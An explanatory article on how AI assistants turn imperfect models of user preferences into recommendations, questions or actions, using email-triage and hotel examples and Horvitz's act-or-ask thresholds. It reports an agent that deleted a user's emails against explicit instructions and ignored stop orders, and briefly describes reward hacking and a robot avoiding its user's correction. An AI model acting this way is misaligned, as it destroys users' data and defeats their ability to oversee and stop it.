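# How AI systems act on imperfect models of what users want

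## What does it mean to act on a model of someone's preferences?

Software that works on a person's behalf usually has to guess what that person wants. A film service chooses which titles to show first, a calendar tool proposes a meeting time, and an AI agent (a program built around a language model that can take actions such as sending mail or moving files) picks a flight. Few users spell out their tastes in full, so the system relies on a preference model, a learned representation of what a person wants, to predict which outcomes they would prefer. Deciding how to act on those predictions is a separate problem, and a system can still do it badly when its predictions are good.

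Take an email assistant that has tracked how its user handles her mail for three months. She deletes most newsletters from shops, usually without opening them, and the assistant has picked up the pattern. Now a newsletter arrives from a shoe shop. The assistant could:

- do nothing, and leave the message in the inbox;
- ask her whether she wants it;
- recommend deletion, say with a label beside the message, and leave the click to her;
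- archive it, which she can reverse with a search, provided she notices that something is missing;
- delete it for good;
- adopt a standing rule that sends all future mail from this shop, or from every shop, to the archive or the bin.

The standing rule has the widest effect, because a mistake about one newsletter repeats with every newsletter that follows, and the user no longer sees the messages that would have helped her notice it.

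Developers have built assistants at several points along this range. In 1995, MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers* described Maxims, an email agent from Pattie Maes's group at the MIT Media Lab that learned from a user's habits and suggested an action for each message in an added column. Microsoft's Exchange team let its software move the mail. According to Winn's *Uncluttering Your Inbox*, the system predicts whether a user will reply to a new message, delete it or leave it unread, and puts likely clutter in a separate place where the user can go through it in one sitting. Google may be planning a more active assistant. *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you* (Gangwar and AssembleDebug, 2026) reports text in the Gmail app, which is weak evidence of what Google will ship, that points to tasks Gemini, Google's AI model, would carry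 out itself. Gemini would wait for the user's confirmation before sending any email.

These distinctions matter in practice. In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox and to take no action until she told it to. It began deleting emails anyway. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she twice ordered it to stop, then ran to the computer to kill the processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost. Afterwards the agent wrote her instruction into its memory file as a permanent rule. She had asked only for a recommendation, but the agent also deleted emails and created a standing rule. Even a perfect prediction of which messages she valued would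 not have excused the deletions, because they were outside the agent's authorization scope, the set of actions she had permitted.

### What a preference model looks like inside

The survey *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which users state directly, from implicit ones, which a system infers from behaviour and context. Gmail's AI Inbox relies partly on inference. According to Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era*, it identifies important people using signals including whom the user emails often and what the messages suggest about the relationship. Thompson, Göker and Langley (2011), in *A Personalized System for Conversational Recommendations*, chose inference for their restaurant adviser because long questionnaires irritate people, and because people often cannot say what they prefer until they know more about the options. They conceded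 that users may not understand or trust a system whose behaviour changes from one session to the next.

Systems can build different kinds of model from this material. One is a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. For the newsletter, it might give 1.0 to "archived, inbox tidy", 0.8 to "still in the inbox" and 0 to "gone, and she needed the discount code". These numbers let a system trade one thing against another, such as a tidier inbox against the occasional lost message. Nobody can observe them, so either a designer makes them up or the system estimates them from what people do and say.

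Comparisons are relatively easy to collect, and developers use them to train reward models. A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that gives each output a score. A person picks the better of two outputs, and training pushes the score of that output above the score of the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this method to train agents in settings that supplied no reward. A person compared short stretches of behaviour, and the agent then tried to score highly on the reward function those comparisons implied. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version for language models, in which developers collect preference data, train a reward model on it and then optimise the language model against the scores.

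The usual bridge between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives the probability of preferring one option to another from the difference in their scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of options A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model scores archiving the shoe-shop newsletter at 2.0 and leaving it in the inbox at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that she would choose the archive about 82 times in 100. Equal scores would give 50 per cent, and scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would again give 82 per cent, because only the difference enters the formula. A single reward score is therefore not a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A developer who wants to use it to measure confidence, for instance to decide when a safety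 check should step in, has to add a step that converts scores into probabilities.

According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula also assumes that preferences are transitive (someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), that one number captures them, that only the difference between scores matters, and that it makes no difference who did the comparing. The guide adds that real preferences often break these assumptions. Our email user cares about a tidy inbox and about not missing a bargain, and a single score has to set a trade-off between the two that she may never have decided on herself.

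A reward model of this kind normally yields a point estimate, a single best guess at the person's preferences, which the system treats as certain. The alternative is a posterior, a probability distribution over possible preferences given the evidence. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds on whether the user has no use for shop newsletters or wants them for the occasional offer. It assumes that someone with no use for newsletters deletes 90 per cent of them unopened, and that someone who wants them deletes 30 per cent unopened. Bayes' rule weights each possibility by how likely it made the observed behaviour, so one unopened deletion raises the probability that she has no use for newsletters from 50 to 75 per cent. A second raises it to 90 per cent, and a third to about 96.

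*Preference Construction* (2025) gives two reasons for keeping a posterior over models of the user's preferences. The system does not have to pick one model arbitrarily when several fit, and a mistake by the user cannot rule out the correct model. If she accidentally deletes a message from her landlord, a method that keeps only the models consistent with every observation would discard all those in which the landlord matters, while a posterior would only give them less weight.

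Language models have made it practical to describe a user's preferences in a written profile, such as "keeps replies short; ignores shop newsletters". A user can read and correct such a profile, which is hard to do with the weights of a neural network. But the profile can be incomplete. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), an agent studied how users revised its drafts of emails and summaries, then described their preferences in short phrases that captured only some of what they wanted. Most often it missed that they liked brief text or short sentences, even where the edits plainly showed it. A profile can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) built this difficulty into its tests by giving each user different preferences for different kinds of task, such as an email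 to a boss and one to a family member.

### From a prediction to a decision

None of these forms contains an instruction. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz describes LookOut, a scheduling assistant for Microsoft Outlook that estimated what the user wanted and chose how to act in separate steps. A text classifier, which he first trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar and half not, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then weighed the drawbacks and benefits of doing nothing, starting a dialogue or going ahead by comparing their expected utilities. An action's expected utility is its value averaged over the possibilities, weighted by their probability, so how sure a system should be before it acts depends on the stakes. When LookOut could not work out a day and time from a message, it did less,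 opening the calendar at the most likely week and leaving the rest to the user.

A system's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation. In an experiment on flight recommendations, *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) separates the assistant's beliefs about the user's hidden preference, the choice policy that turns those beliefs into probabilities over three flights, and the flight it recommends. The recommendation alone doesn't show how strongly the policy favours that flight, which starts to matter when the assistant can also book it. An assistant that puts 51 per cent on a flight makes the same recommendation as one that puts 99 per cent on it, so a test that scores only recommendations cannot distinguish them.

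In the inbox example, suppose the assistant accurately estimates a 90 per cent chance that the user would delete each of a hundred newsletters. She would want to keep about ten. If the assistant archives all hundred, she may have to search for those ten. If it deletes them all, she loses the ten. If it asks about each one, she keeps the ten but is interrupted a hundred times, which is probably worse than having no assistant. These outcomes differ even though the assistant's prediction is the same, and equally accurate, in each case.

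Predicting that a user will delete an email is also different from knowing that she wants the assistant to delete it for her. She may glance at the subject line, see that a sale ends on Friday, and then delete the message because she needs nothing else from it. If the assistant deletes it automatically, she won't see the subject line.

Designers add another layer when they choose how to score the assistant. They cannot measure whether the user is better off, so they might count how often she leaves the assistant's actions in place. That count is a proxy reward, a measurable score that a system optimises in place of what people want. The count is flawed because it would include permanent deletions, which the user cannot undo. An assistant that exploited this flaw would be reward hacking, which means scoring well through behaviour that she does not want. Lambert describes the signal from reward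 models in general as "at best a proxy objective".

### Three ways the model can be wrong

The simplest fault is too little data. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) treats the extreme case, called the cold start, in which the system has observed no choices. The posterior then equals the prior, the distribution the system held before seeing any evidence, so everything "personal" about its predictions comes from other people or from a default. In email, the shortage is worse than it looks. Spam filters learn from a huge common pool of reports, but importance is personal, as Wiggins argues in *Personal information firehose*, and any one user supplies perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Winn gives the example of a project update that is clutter for one employee and essential for a colleague on the project. Our user's accountant writes once a year, so three months of history may contain nothing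 from him. A point estimate doesn't show how much data is behind it. It may be 50 per cent because the assistant has never seen such a message, or because it has seen two hundred and she kept half. Asking the user a single question would help far more in the first case.

If a model is misspecified, meaning that it makes a wrong assumption about how behaviour reflects wants, more data of the same kind will not correct the error. The assistant above assumed that people who want newsletters delete only 30 per cent of them unopened. But suppose her phone displays the offer in the notification, so that people who want newsletters delete 90 per cent unopened, the same share as people who have no use for them. Her deletions then carry no information about which kind of user she is, and the odds should stay even. The assistant still multiplies them by three with each deletion, so after ten it puts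 the odds at about 59,000 to 1 that she has no use for newsletters. Another year of the same evidence would push those odds higher.

*Characterizing and Predicting Email Deferral Behavior* (2019) notes that people put off a message because it is unimportant, because it is very important and needs a careful reply, or for reasons unrelated to the message, such as a heavy workload or a small screen. An assistant that took delay for indifference would bury some of the messages its user was saving for a careful reply. People who know the users can sometimes catch such mistakes. Winn told TechRadar's *How Microsoft's Clutter can tame your email inbox and save you time* that the Exchange team would review his group's early assumptions and point out where people used Outlook differently, and the researchers would then change the model.

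Wants also change. The flight experiment held the user's hidden preference constant, which simplifies the mathematics. *Where and What* (2026), on conversational recommendation, instead models a preference state that evolves during the dialogue, with a term for how it changes at each step. Even if the original assistant's 90 and 30 per cent are correct, treating the preference as constant makes it slow to adapt. The user has deleted twenty newsletters unopened. Then she moves house, needs furniture and starts to open them. Each opening favours "wants them" by seven to one (70 per cent against 10), yet she has to open twelve in a row before the assistant rates "wants them" as more likely. The deletions were accurate evidence of what she wanted before the move, but her wants have since changed.

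Giving old evidence less weight shortens the delay, but it also reduces the assistant's data, and there was hardly any to begin with for someone like the accountant. A complaint also doesn't show what caused it. When she retrieves a furniture catalogue from the archive, the assistant may have seen too few catalogues, misread her deletions or missed the move, and her action looks the same in all three cases.

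## How is a preference model turned into a recommendation?

An assistant with a posterior over its user's preferences can use it to rank options by expected utility. Suppose a booking assistant infers from a traveller's last few trips that she wants a quiet hotel with probability 0.6 and a central one with probability 0.4. Hotel A is quiet but far out, B is central but noisy, and C is fairly quiet and fairly central. The assistant scores each hotel under each preference, then ranks the hotels by their average score, weighted by the two probabilities.

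| Hotel | Value if she wants quiet (probability 0.6) | Value if she wants central (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

C comes first, although it is nobody's favourite. If w stands for one possible set of preferences and u(x, w) for the value of option x under it, the calculation is

expected utility of x = sum over all w of P(w) × u(x, w)

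*On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) describes this as the standard Bayesian criterion for a system uncertain about someone's utility function.

### Ranking without the full posterior

A system with only a point estimate might assume the more likely preference, quiet. It would score A at 1 and recommend it, and four times in ten the hotel would be no use to the traveller. The two methods disagree when the probability that she wants quiet is between 0.35 and 0.65. Above 0.65 both recommend A, which then has the highest expected utility, and below 0.35 both recommend B.

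Even when an assistant is confident about a user, acting on its single best guess can lead to a different recommendation from maximising expected utility. Suppose an assistant is 97 per cent sure that a user has no nut allergy, and a satay restaurant is worth 1 to her if she has none and −50 if she has one. The restaurant's expected utility is 0.97 − 1.50, or −0.53, so a plain café worth 0.6 in either case is the better suggestion. An assistant that treated "no allergy" as certain would recommend the satay restaurant.

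The best guess can also be an average of the possible preferences. Averaging doesn't make a single suggestion worse when an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. The traveller's average weights are 0.6 for quiet and 0.4 for a central location, so C again scores 0.65 and wins. But averaging can fail badly when value isn't a weighted sum. If someone is equally likely to want to land at 9 a.m. or 9 p.m., the average is 3 p.m., which may not suit her in either case.

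Probabilities have to come from somewhere, and a new service may have no sound basis for them. Minimax regret does without them. For each option, the system works out how far it could fall short of the best available choice, then recommends the option whose worst shortfall is smallest:

maximum regret of x = largest value, over all possible w, of [u(best option under w, w) − u(x, w)]

If the traveller wants a central hotel, B is worth 1 to her and A is worth 0, so A can fall short by 1. B can fall short by the same amount if she wants quiet. C never falls short by more than 0.35, so it is the best choice under minimax regret, as it was under expected utility. C would still be the minimax regret choice if the assistant were 95 per cent sure that she wanted quiet, even though A would then have an expected utility of 0.95. The two methods can differ because minimax regret considers only the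 worst case. Minimising average regret ranks options exactly as expected utility does, as Viappiani and Boutilier point out.

With minimax regret, a preference with a probability of one in a thousand can decide the recommendation, so a designer has to be careful about which preferences count as possible. Viappiani and Boutilier recommend neither method over the other. Minimax regret gives a guarantee about the worst case and is easy to update, since each answer from the user rules out the preferences that conflict with it, but a careless answer can rule out the user's true preferences. Expected utility avoids that problem, but it takes more computation and needs a prior that may be hard to obtain. Some systems that hold a posterior still use a regret rule to save computation, according to *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019).

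### Why a good menu is not a list of the best single items

Travel sites usually show several hotels at once. If this one has room for two, the best pair is A and B, even though B has the lowest score of the three. That pair is worth 1.0, because it includes the traveller's ideal hotel whether she wants quiet or a central location. The two highest-ranked hotels, C and A, are worth less together. A traveller who wants quiet will pick A, worth 1, and one who wants a central location will pick C, worth 0.65, so the pair is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.86.

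Viappiani and Boutilier value a menu by the expected utility of whatever the user picks from it:

value of menu S = sum over all w of P(w) × [sum over x in S of P(she picks x, given w) × u(x, w)]

On this measure, the k highest-scoring items are the best menu of k items for a user who picks at random. For a user who chooses with some care, a better menu usually covers the different things she might want. Varying the products isn't enough, since two hotels with different architecture and breakfasts add little if both are quiet and far from the center.

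How much the traveller gains from a menu depends on how well she picks. If she picks the wrong hotel from A and B with probability e, that menu is worth 1 − e, so it beats offering C alone if e is below 35 per cent. If she is equally likely to pick wrongly from a menu of C and A, offering A and B is better than offering C and A only if e is below about 26 per cent.

In practice she would probably confuse C and A more often, because they are closer in value to her. The logistic response model, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to menus of any length, captures this. Under this model, a traveller who chooses wrongly between A and B 27 per cent of the time chooses wrongly between A and C 41 per cent of the time if she wants quiet and 34 per cent if she wants a central location. The menu of A and B, which has the wider contrast, is then still worth more, at 0.73 compared with 0.68 for the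 menu of A and C.

Mistakes in choosing can also make a longer menu worse. Suppose each hotel other than her favourite has a 10 per cent chance of being picked. A and B together are worth 0.90. Adding C, the best single suggestion, lowers the value to 0.865 because it gives her another hotel to pick by mistake. If she always picked her favourite, adding C would not change the value.

Searching every possible menu takes too long with a large catalogue. A greedy method instead starts with the best single item and keeps adding whichever item raises the menu's value most. If the user picks without error, this always yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best menu's value. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) notes this guarantee and applies the method to advice for people who want to reverse an automated decision. The guarantee depends on diminishing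 returns, meaning that an item adds less to a large menu than to a small one. With the three hotels, the greedy method picks C and then A. This menu has 86 per cent of the best value, but the method misses the best pair because it keeps C after choosing it first.

### When the best menu is also the best question

The assistant learns about the traveller's taste from the hotel she picks, so a menu also works as a question. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under fairly general conditions, the best menu is also the most informative question of its type. Under those conditions, the assistant doesn't have to choose between showing hotels she will like and showing hotels that reveal her taste.

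Here, a question is judged by its value of information, meaning how much it improves the single recommendation the assistant makes next. Before any question, the best recommendation is C, worth 0.65. If the traveller picks accurately between A and B, the assistant learns which preference she has and can recommend something worth 1.0, so the question's value of information is 0.35.

C and A would make an equally good question. If she picks A, she wants quiet. If she picks C, she wants a central location, and the assistant can then recommend B. This pair is worth 1.0 as a question but only 0.86 as a menu. The proof replaces each item with what the assistant would recommend if she picked it, so A stays and C becomes B. The new menu is worth at least as much to her as the old pair was as a question. The same replacement works on any set of options, so no question can be worth more than the best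 menu. The best menu is worth at least as much when used as a question, because the assistant can always recommend the item she picks, so it is also the best question.

The result is exact if the user always picks her favourite from the menu. If she picks each of the other options with the same small probability, the result holds for menus of at most a given size, because the replacement step can produce the same item twice, which shortens the menu. Under the logistic model, the best menu is only close to the best question, and there is a limit on how much worse it can be.

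The proof also applies only when the system plans one step ahead. A system that planned five questions together might open with a menu that was less useful by itself, although Viappiani and Boutilier note that such planning is impractical for problems of realistic size. The result also doesn't cover a separate question such as "do you mind street noise?", which may be quicker for the traveller to answer but interrupts her. And it assumes that she has stable preferences of a known form. Viappiani and Boutilier concede that people often construct their preferences while they choose, in which case a menu may influence the preferences it is supposed to measure.

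*Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) gives the matching result for minimax regret, which requires accurate answers. The result is plausible in the hotel example because either A or B is ideal under each preference, so showing both leaves no possible shortfall. In practice, a shop doesn't need a questioning phase before it starts recommending, and a customer who leaves early has still seen good options.

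The equivalence also saves computation. On a catalogue of 506 items, an exact search for the best question took two weeks, while an exact search for the best menu took two days. Repeating the replacement step until the menu stopped changing took 0.05 seconds, though this shortcut can stop at a menu that isn't the best. Most of the simulations found the best product after a few questions, but unlike real customers, simulated ones don't get bored or misread the screen.

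### Choosing options for someone who is unsure of her own ranking

So far the traveller has known what she wants, though she sometimes picked wrongly, and the assistant has been uncertain. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) models people who can misjudge their own ranking and whose true ranking also differs from the algorithm's. The algorithm ranks the items, possibly with random errors, and shows the person its top k. She then picks the one that seems best to her at that moment.

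The paper illustrates this with a map service. Alice's true order for three routes is 1, 2, 3, and only route 1 has any value to her. Choosing on her own, she mistakes route 2 for the best one time in ten and otherwise picks route 1. An algorithm that shared her ranking and showed her its top two routes would show 1 and 2, and she would still be wrong one time in ten. If the algorithm wrongly ranks route 3 above route 2, it shows 1 and 3, and she picks route 1 every time because the route she confuses with it is no longer an option.

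Song and colleagues generalise this by comparing two algorithms that are identical except that one swaps a pair of items relative to the person's true order. The swap makes the algorithm less likely to show the better of the two items, and the person picks each of the remaining items at least as often. She gains if both swapped items are among those she values least, because some of the extra picks go to items she values, but she loses if the swap demotes her favourite. When only the favourite has any value to her, the best algorithm puts it first and lists the rest in the reverse of her true order.

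These theorems support a narrower claim than the one in the paper's abstract, that people gain more from a misaligned algorithm than from an aligned one. In a simulation with four items and a menu of two, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered when the items were close in value. As the gaps widened, the aligned algorithm did best at first, and misaligned ones overtook it only once the favourite was worth far more than the rest. Song and colleagues suggest that designers put less effort into alignment where people know their own preferences poorly. That advice needs a limit, because in their model a person whose judgement is very noisy can be harmed by a swap among items they value.

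The benefit also depends on the algorithm identifying the favourite correctly, which a system with an imperfect preference model may not do. If the booking assistant drops hotel B as a distraction from A, four times in ten it will have dropped the hotel the traveller wanted.

A single algorithm often serves many people who don't all gain from the same menu. The paper distinguishes total welfare, averaged over everyone, from "uplift", which requires every type of person to do better than they would without the algorithm. If 99 per cent of users share one taste and 1 per cent have the opposite, the menu with the highest total welfare suits the majority and leaves the minority worse off than with no algorithm. A little randomness can help the minority by occasionally putting their favourite on the menu, where most other users will ignore it. However, total welfare is always highest with a suitable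 ranking and no randomness.

Song and colleagues tested this trade-off on about 5,000 people's sushi rankings, using five kinds of sushi and a menu of three. The menu with the highest total welfare left noticeably fewer people better off than two alternatives, one based on the most common ranking and one chosen to benefit as many people as possible. Past a certain point, as people chose more accurately, a smaller share of them gained from any of the menus. The researchers treated each recorded ranking as that person's true preference, added simulated errors, and assigned values according to each item's place in the ranking. They also assumed that the algorithm knew how tastes were distributed and that the order of items on a menu had no effect, which they say is almost certainly false.

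### Advising someone whose biases are unknown

A person may also turn down a good suggestion for reasons that have little to do with how much she would enjoy it. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (De Peuter and Kaski, 2022) introduced AI-Advised Decision-making (AIAD), in which the assistant estimates both a user's goals and her biases while she works. Its advice takes the form "have you considered doing this?", and she is free to ignore it.

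The assistant holds a joint posterior over the user's goal and bias. It assumes that she thinks of an action, usually a good one, then compares it with the assistant's suggestion and switches with a probability that depends on the difference in value, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. To choose its advice, the assistant repeatedly draws a possible user from the posterior and simulates how she would respond and what would follow. This favours suggestions that should help her, and also those whose acceptance or refusal would teach the assistant something useful for later. After each real response, the assistant updates the posterior. Planning takes a lot of computation, averaging about ten hours of processor time for one simulated day trip.

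In the day-trip experiment, each simulated user chose from 100 attractions to fill 12 hours. Users differed in their interests and in how much they were willing to pay for admission. About half also had an anchoring bias, meaning that they refused to consider adding any attraction more than 500 metres from their current route. If such a user turns down a museum far from her route, an assistant that ignores the bias may conclude that she dislikes museums, even though she would have added one nearby.

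De Peuter and Kaski compared AIAD with several alternatives, including systems that first learned the user's goals, by watching her or asking her to compare trips, and then planned the rest for her. Over 75 runs, users with AIAD had significantly better trips from the 18th interaction onwards. A version that could also edit the trip directly did better from the 8th, though users could no longer block a bad change. Versions that assumed every user was anchored, or that none was, did significantly worse after 11 interactions than AIAD, which estimated each user's bias.

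In the second experiment, simulated users managed an inventory of three products over 50 rounds. Some overestimated demand and others underestimated it. Users with AIAD earned an average reward of 185.5, compared with 123.7 for users with no help and 165.6 for the best system that learned the user's goals and then took over. A system that knew the true goals from the start and made every decision itself reached 187.6. With very few interactions, however, it was better to automate immediately based on the prior, because advice takes time to have an effect.

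AIAD estimated users' goals for the day trips only slightly better than its rivals did. De Peuter and Kaski say this difference is too small to explain AIAD's lead, which they attribute more to the user's ability to reject advice. Bad advice does little harm if she ignores it, while a bad automatic change goes straight into the plan.

They also tracked how often users accepted advice as the assistant's model of them improved. Over the first five interactions of a day trip, the error in the estimated goals fell and acceptance rose sharply. Much of the rise came in the first two interactions, by which time the assistant identified users' biases with 95 per cent accuracy. Between the fifth and tenth interactions, the estimates kept improving but acceptance stayed level. After the tenth, acceptance dropped steeply although the estimates were no worse, probably because the trips were filling up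 and few worthwhile additions remained. Acceptance of randomly chosen suggestions fell at about the same stage, which supports this explanation.

The acceptance rate can also rise without the user model becoming more accurate. The version of AIAD that could edit trips had a higher acceptance rate for its first suggestion, before it had learned anything about the user. It had already added attractions itself, so more of the remaining ones lay within 500 metres of the route. A designer who judged the user model by the acceptance rate would have misread both this early advantage and the later drop.

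All the users in these experiments were simulated, and they behaved almost exactly as the assistant's model of them assumed. On the day trips, they were also far better at judging a suggestion than at thinking of an action themselves, because the setting that controls how reliably they chose the better option was ten times higher for judging suggestions. Bad advice was therefore unlikely to harm them, since they could usually reject it. De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that some biases could lead people to follow bad advice, and that an assistant with a very accurate model of its user could exploit her biases to weaken her control.

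## When should a system act, ask or do nothing?

Some bad advice from De Peuter and Kaski's assistant was tolerable because users were free to ignore it. An assistant that carries out its own suggestions lacks that protection, so it needs a rule for when a prediction is strong enough to act on. Horvitz set out such a rule in 1999, and researchers still build on it. The rule ranks only the actions the user has permitted.

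Horvitz starts from four outcomes. The user either wants something done or doesn't, and the system either does it or doesn't. Each outcome gets a utility between 0 and 1. If p is the probability that she wants the action, given the evidence, then

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

expected utility of doing nothing = p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

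On a graph with p along the bottom, both are straight lines. They cross at a threshold, p*, and acting is better above it. Setting the two expressions equal gives

p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Harm here means how much worse an unwanted action is than doing nothing, and benefit means how much better a wanted action is than doing nothing. If the two are equal, the system should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 50 per cent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, that probability should be above 90 per cent.

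Suppose the email assistant could permanently delete a shop newsletter. Deleting it is worth 1 if the user wants it deleted and 0 if she doesn't. Doing nothing is worth 1 if she wants to keep it and 0.6 if she wants it deleted, since she then has to deal with it herself. The harm from a wrong deletion is therefore 1 and the benefit from a correct one is 0.4, so the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71.

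### Adding a question

Asking adds a third line to the graph. Horvitz points out that a question is usually better than an unwanted action, but not as good as doing what the user wanted. For the newsletter, suppose asking is worth 0.9 if she wants it deleted and 0.85 if she doesn't. Both values assume she answers correctly and the assistant does as she says, so the only loss is the interruption.

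| Option | Value if she wants it deleted | Value if she wants to keep it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 1 | 0 | p |
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 1 | 1 − 0.4p |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 + 0.05p |

Asking is worth more than doing nothing once p rises above about 0.33, where 0.85 + 0.05p = 1 − 0.4p. Deleting is worth more than asking once p rises above about 0.89, where p = 0.85 + 0.05p. So the assistant should do nothing when p is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.89, and delete when it is higher. When p is 0.6, for instance, deleting is worth 0.60, doing nothing 0.76 and asking 0.88.

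Sometimes asking isn't the best option at any probability. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a more general result, in which the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest at that point. If interruptions are twice as bad for this user, asking is worth 0.8 if the user wants the deletion and 0.7 if not, and the range in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.60 and 0.78. If they are three times as bad, the asking line is never the highest, and the assistant should do nothing below 0.71 and delete above it.

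### How LookOut applied the rule

LookOut, Horvitz's scheduling assistant, got p from its text classifier, a linear support vector machine, which sorts items into two groups by weighting their features. LookOut waited if p was below the lower threshold and asked the user if p was between the two. If p was above the upper threshold, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could edit before saving.

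LookOut came with default utilities, but users could enter their own, and the program would work out the two thresholds from them. Users could also set the thresholds directly, though Horvitz notes that doing so still involves a judgement about utilities.

When LookOut was unsure, it could also do less, for example by opening the calendar to the right week instead of scheduling an appointment. This helps the user less than a finished appointment, but a wrong appointment takes more work to undo.

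The thresholds should also change with the situation. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone who is concentrating, which raises the threshold for acting, and less annoying on a large screen, which lowers it. The threshold also falls when the user is in a hurry, because failing to help then does more harm. Horvitz also measured how long several users spent on a message before they opened the scheduling tools themselves. They waited longer with longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. He does not report testing whether the thresholds left users better off.

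### Why reversible actions need less confidence

Now suppose the assistant can archive the newsletter instead of deleting it. Archiving is still worth 1 if she wants the message out of her inbox, but 0.6 if she doesn't, because she can get it back. Its expected utility is 0.6 + 0.4p, which exceeds that of asking when p is above 0.71. Between 0.71 and 0.89, the assistant should ask before deleting but can archive without asking. The lower threshold stays at 0.33 because it depends only on the values of asking and doing nothing.

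An undo button helps only if the user knows she needs it, so the 0.6 depends on how often she notices that a message is missing. Suppose an archived message is worth 0.9 if she recovers it in time and 0 if she doesn't. If she notices two times in three, the average is 0.6. If she notices one time in three, the average is 0.3, and the threshold for archiving rises to 0.85.

With these numbers, the assistant would never have a reason to delete a message, since archiving is just as good when she wants it gone and better when she doesn't. If a full archive is a slight nuisance, so that archiving a message she wants gone is worth 0.97 rather than 1, deleting is better only when the probability that she wants it gone is above 0.95.

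### What an answer is worth

These thresholds come from the value of information, which is how much an answer is expected to improve the system's choice. At a probability of 0.7, the assistant's best choice without asking is to do nothing, which is worth 0.72. With a truthful answer it would always do the right thing, which is worth 1. The answer is worth the difference, 0.28, and interrupting the user loses 0.115 on average, so the assistant should ask. If it can archive instead, its best choice without asking is already worth 0.88. The same answer is then worth only 0.12, barely more than the loss from interrupting.

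An answer has no value of this kind if it can't change what the system does. At 0.95 the assistant is nearly always right to delete, so an answer is worth 0.05, about half the burden of interrupting the user to ask. But if one answer would settle the next 20 newsletters from the same shop, it is worth about 1.0 for a single interruption. A system that evaluates only the current message will leave out the answer's value for later ones.

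Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, explains in an essay on Arbital why a system that maximises a point estimate has no reason to ask. His example is a robot that has to deliver an item to the user's home or office. The robot assigns a 60 per cent probability to home being the right place and 40 per cent to the office. Delivering to the right place is worth 1, and delivering to the wrong place is worth 0. On its way, the robot could pass the restaurant where the user is having lunch, and the user would correct it if it was going to the wrong place.

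Passing the restaurant raises the expected utility of the delivery from 0.6 to 1. But a robot that acts on its best guess scores everything as if home were certainly right. It expects the user to send it to the office four times in ten, and it counts that as a failure. Passing the restaurant therefore appears to lower its score from 1 to 0.6, so it would accept a detour that took up to 0.4 off its score to avoid the user. Making the robot less able to predict its own behaviour doesn't help much, because it still wouldn't seek the user's opinion and might go round in circles as its goal changed.

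Christiano offers two remedies. The robot could learn what the user thinks of its methods as well as its results, since the user would obviously object to being avoided. Or it could keep one fixed goal, to satisfy the user's preferences, whatever they turn out to be given all its observations, including future ones. The robot would then treat those preferences as a fact to find out, like the user's office address, and value information about them as it would any other useful information. The second remedy is neater, but it gets difficult when the robot can't compute the posterior. Christiano thought both workable and did not consider the problem a serious obstacle.

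*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with a method called REVOIR. A language model proposes several readings of a request and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then drafts possible questions, simulates the user's answers under the different readings, and estimates how good its eventual action would be. It asks only if the best question has a higher estimated value than acting now, even after a penalty for asking. If the user can correct a finished action, REVOIR simulates the correction too, so the estimated value of acting includes what the system would learn from it.

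Researchers tested REVOIR on a household simulation in which an agent cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked by about six percentage points. Without the examples, it only matched that agent, though with one-eleventh as many questions, so some of the lead comes from the examples rather than from better decisions about when to ask.

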